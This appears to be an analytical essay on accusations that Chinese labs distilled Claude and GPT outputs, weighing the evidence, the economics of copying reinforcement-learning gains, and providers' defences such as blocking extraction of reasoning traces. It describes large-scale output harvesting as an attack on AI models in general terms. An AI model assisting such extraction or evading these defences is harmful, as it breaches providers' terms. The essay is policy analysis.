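In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* made the first detailed accusations, saying that three Chinese labs had collected Claude's answers to train competing models, mainly for coding, tool use and agent tasks. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. If each exchange had about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, the totals would be 1.5 billion, 34 billion and 130 billion tokens. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for RL. MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

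These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation explains most of the catching up. MiniMax made by far the most requests, but it developed none of the Chinese models that first matched an American record-holder in the earlier comparisons. DeepSeek made the fewest requests and developed two of those models. The counts are not conclusive, because the labs may have taken more from other American companies or made requests that went undetected.

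The White House made a similar accusation against China in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* quotes the agencies as saying this was done "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also call distillation the core of how the companies build models.

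According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on data from a distillation campaign, and that Moonshot used GPT-4o's answers for K2 and Claude Fable 5's for K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training, not the large pretrained model.

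On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot, linking individuals associated with the company to a campaign that began in July (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In October, the technology publication The Information reported that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* says the report cited people with direct knowledge, and that none of the three companies immediately commented.

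### What the companies deny and what remains unproven

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the September advisory, but Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. In the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote the ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the companies broke the providers' terms.

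Nobody has published server logs or training data that would let outsiders check the accusations. Anthropic and OpenAI identified the labs from their own records. Both companies compete with those labs, and Anthropic cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls. When officials made similar claims about K3 in July, researchers objected that the officials had offered no evidence, and some praised the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

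Chinese researchers' own papers document the practice, though at a smaller scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for an article that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one 2024 example, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could make developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

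Accounts of how much distillation contributed differ widely. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also thinks distillation is probably not the main factor. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she accepts strong evidence that Chinese companies have distilled models but considers several other factors at least as important. She notes that distillation mostly supplies training data, so it can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't reproduce a whole model. Her view fits the technical evidence better than the official's. The 4 billion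 tokens DeepSeek used to teach Qwen to reason could not have given Qwen the knowledge it had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

### Discovering is expensive and copying is cheap

Discovering a behaviour takes more compute than copying it, and RL makes the gap unusually large. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, its developer has to generate and process about 100 rollouts for each success, at 8N FLOP per token. A student model of the same size can train on one successful trace at 6N FLOP per token, using less than a hundredth of the compute. The student also learns from every token of the trace, whereas an RL rollout receives only a single grade at the end.

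The cost of copying depends on how many traces the student needs and how long they are, not on how much the leader spent to make the teacher good. Amodei expected catching up to get harder as RL became expensive, which is right if followers have to do all the RL themselves. If they can copy the results, catching up could get easier, because every dollar that moves from pretraining to RL goes into something cheaper to imitate.

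An invented example shows how large the effect could be. The follower always has a tenth of the leader's training compute. It uses one unit to copy everything the leader's model learned from RL and puts the rest into pretraining:

| Leader's pretraining | Leader's RL | Follower's total | Follower's pretraining | Pretraining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 19 | 5.3 |
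| 100 | 900 | 100 | 99 | 1.0 |

Once the leader uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the follower's disadvantage falls by about half. If RL takes nine tenths of the leader's compute, the disadvantage in training disappears, although the leader can still serve ten times as many customers.

The example assumes perfect copying, which is too optimistic. The distilled Qwen models all scored below R1, even in mathematics, and agents also need to be trained on their own attempts at tasks. A follower can save design work by using the teacher model to write tasks and grade attempts, but it still has to generate the rollouts on its own chips. If copying gave the follower only half the benefit of the leader's RL, it would have to get the other half through its own training or do without it.

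The follower also can't start copying until the teacher model is available. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash came out about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. If The Information is right about how V4.1-Flash was trained, copying can be very fast, but the leader keeps working during those six weeks. A follower that only imitates can't overtake its teacher, and would need a better idea of its own or more compute to do so.

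### What hidden traces and the autumn defences change

Copying a model requires access to its output, so leading labs can make copying harder by showing less. Hiding o1's reasoning traces did not stop DeepSeek, which used RL to train R1-Zero to reason and published the method, but the RL needed at the time took little compute. Hiding traces should protect a leader more now that RL takes a lot of compute.

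A model that hides its reasoning traces still has to show its final answers, and a coding agent also has to show the code it writes and the commands it runs, since the customer needs them. A student model can learn from these outputs without seeing the reasoning, though it gets less help with the difficult steps. Anthropic told customers that transcripts of Claude's reasoning are the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

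In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The company had built a system to detect and block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. On several recent models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can have the model read it again, according to Anthropic's support pages.

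A 90% reduction may not be enough. If MiniMax collected 130 billion tokens, cutting that by 90% would leave 13 billion, over three times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Cutting it by 99% would leave 1.3 billion, about a third of DeepSeek's total. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's percentages refer mainly to reasoning tokens, which may have been only part of MiniMax's collection, but it suggests that the difference between 90% and 99% matters a great deal.

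When one company defends its models against distillation, distillers can also move to another. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If that's right, a follower's access to models it can distil depends on the leading company that protects its models least.

Protecting models from distillation also has drawbacks for the leading labs. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. The September advisory proposes that providers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, but The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. A company can instead limit its best model to selected customers, but that protection lasts only until a competitor releases a similar model to everyone.

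There is little evidence so far on whether the defences slow Chinese labs. One source blamed them for part of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, but the new limits on rented chips affected the same release. If distillation is worth four times as many chips to China, as the Institute for Progress estimates, ending it completely would raise the effective ratio from about 4 to 16 and, under the earlier formula, the lag from about 6 months to 12. A backward-looking lag can grow by at most one month per month, so the full effect could not appear before the spring of 2027. Followers would also keep what they had already copied, and could use their own models to train smaller ones.

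### Can all this close a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI concludes that labs with less compute probably can't close the gap completely. It tentatively estimates that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold. It expects little further help from followers inventing their own methods or copying others', because leaders benefit from those methods too. It cautions that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the picture. The lags measured since then are consistent with its conclusion, as they imply an effective compute ratio of about four, which is well below the hardware ratio but well above one.

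The best argument against Epoch AI's conclusion is that the benefit of distillation may not stay at "several times". Epoch AI based its estimate on small models, a few benchmarks and training runs in which RL often used a small share of the compute. In the invented example, the same copying method cuts the gap by a factor of two when RL and pretraining use equal compute, and by a factor of ten when RL uses nine tenths of it. A follower could gain this advantage without better research or more chips, as long as the leaders keep shifting compute towards RL and selling access to the resulting models. The alleged use of Astra weeks after its release suggests that copying remained possible even after OpenAI and Anthropic had spent months trying to prevent it.

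However, the average Chinese lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 5.0 months in 2025 to 6.3 in the first eight months of 2026, before Anthropic's October defences. If copying were already the dominant effect, the lag should have shrunk as American labs moved compute into RL. Copying may have kept the lag from growing faster, but it didn't outweigh the leaders' other advantages. It could still outweigh them in areas such as web design or competition mathematics, where good answers are easy to recognise and a student model can learn most of what it needs from them.
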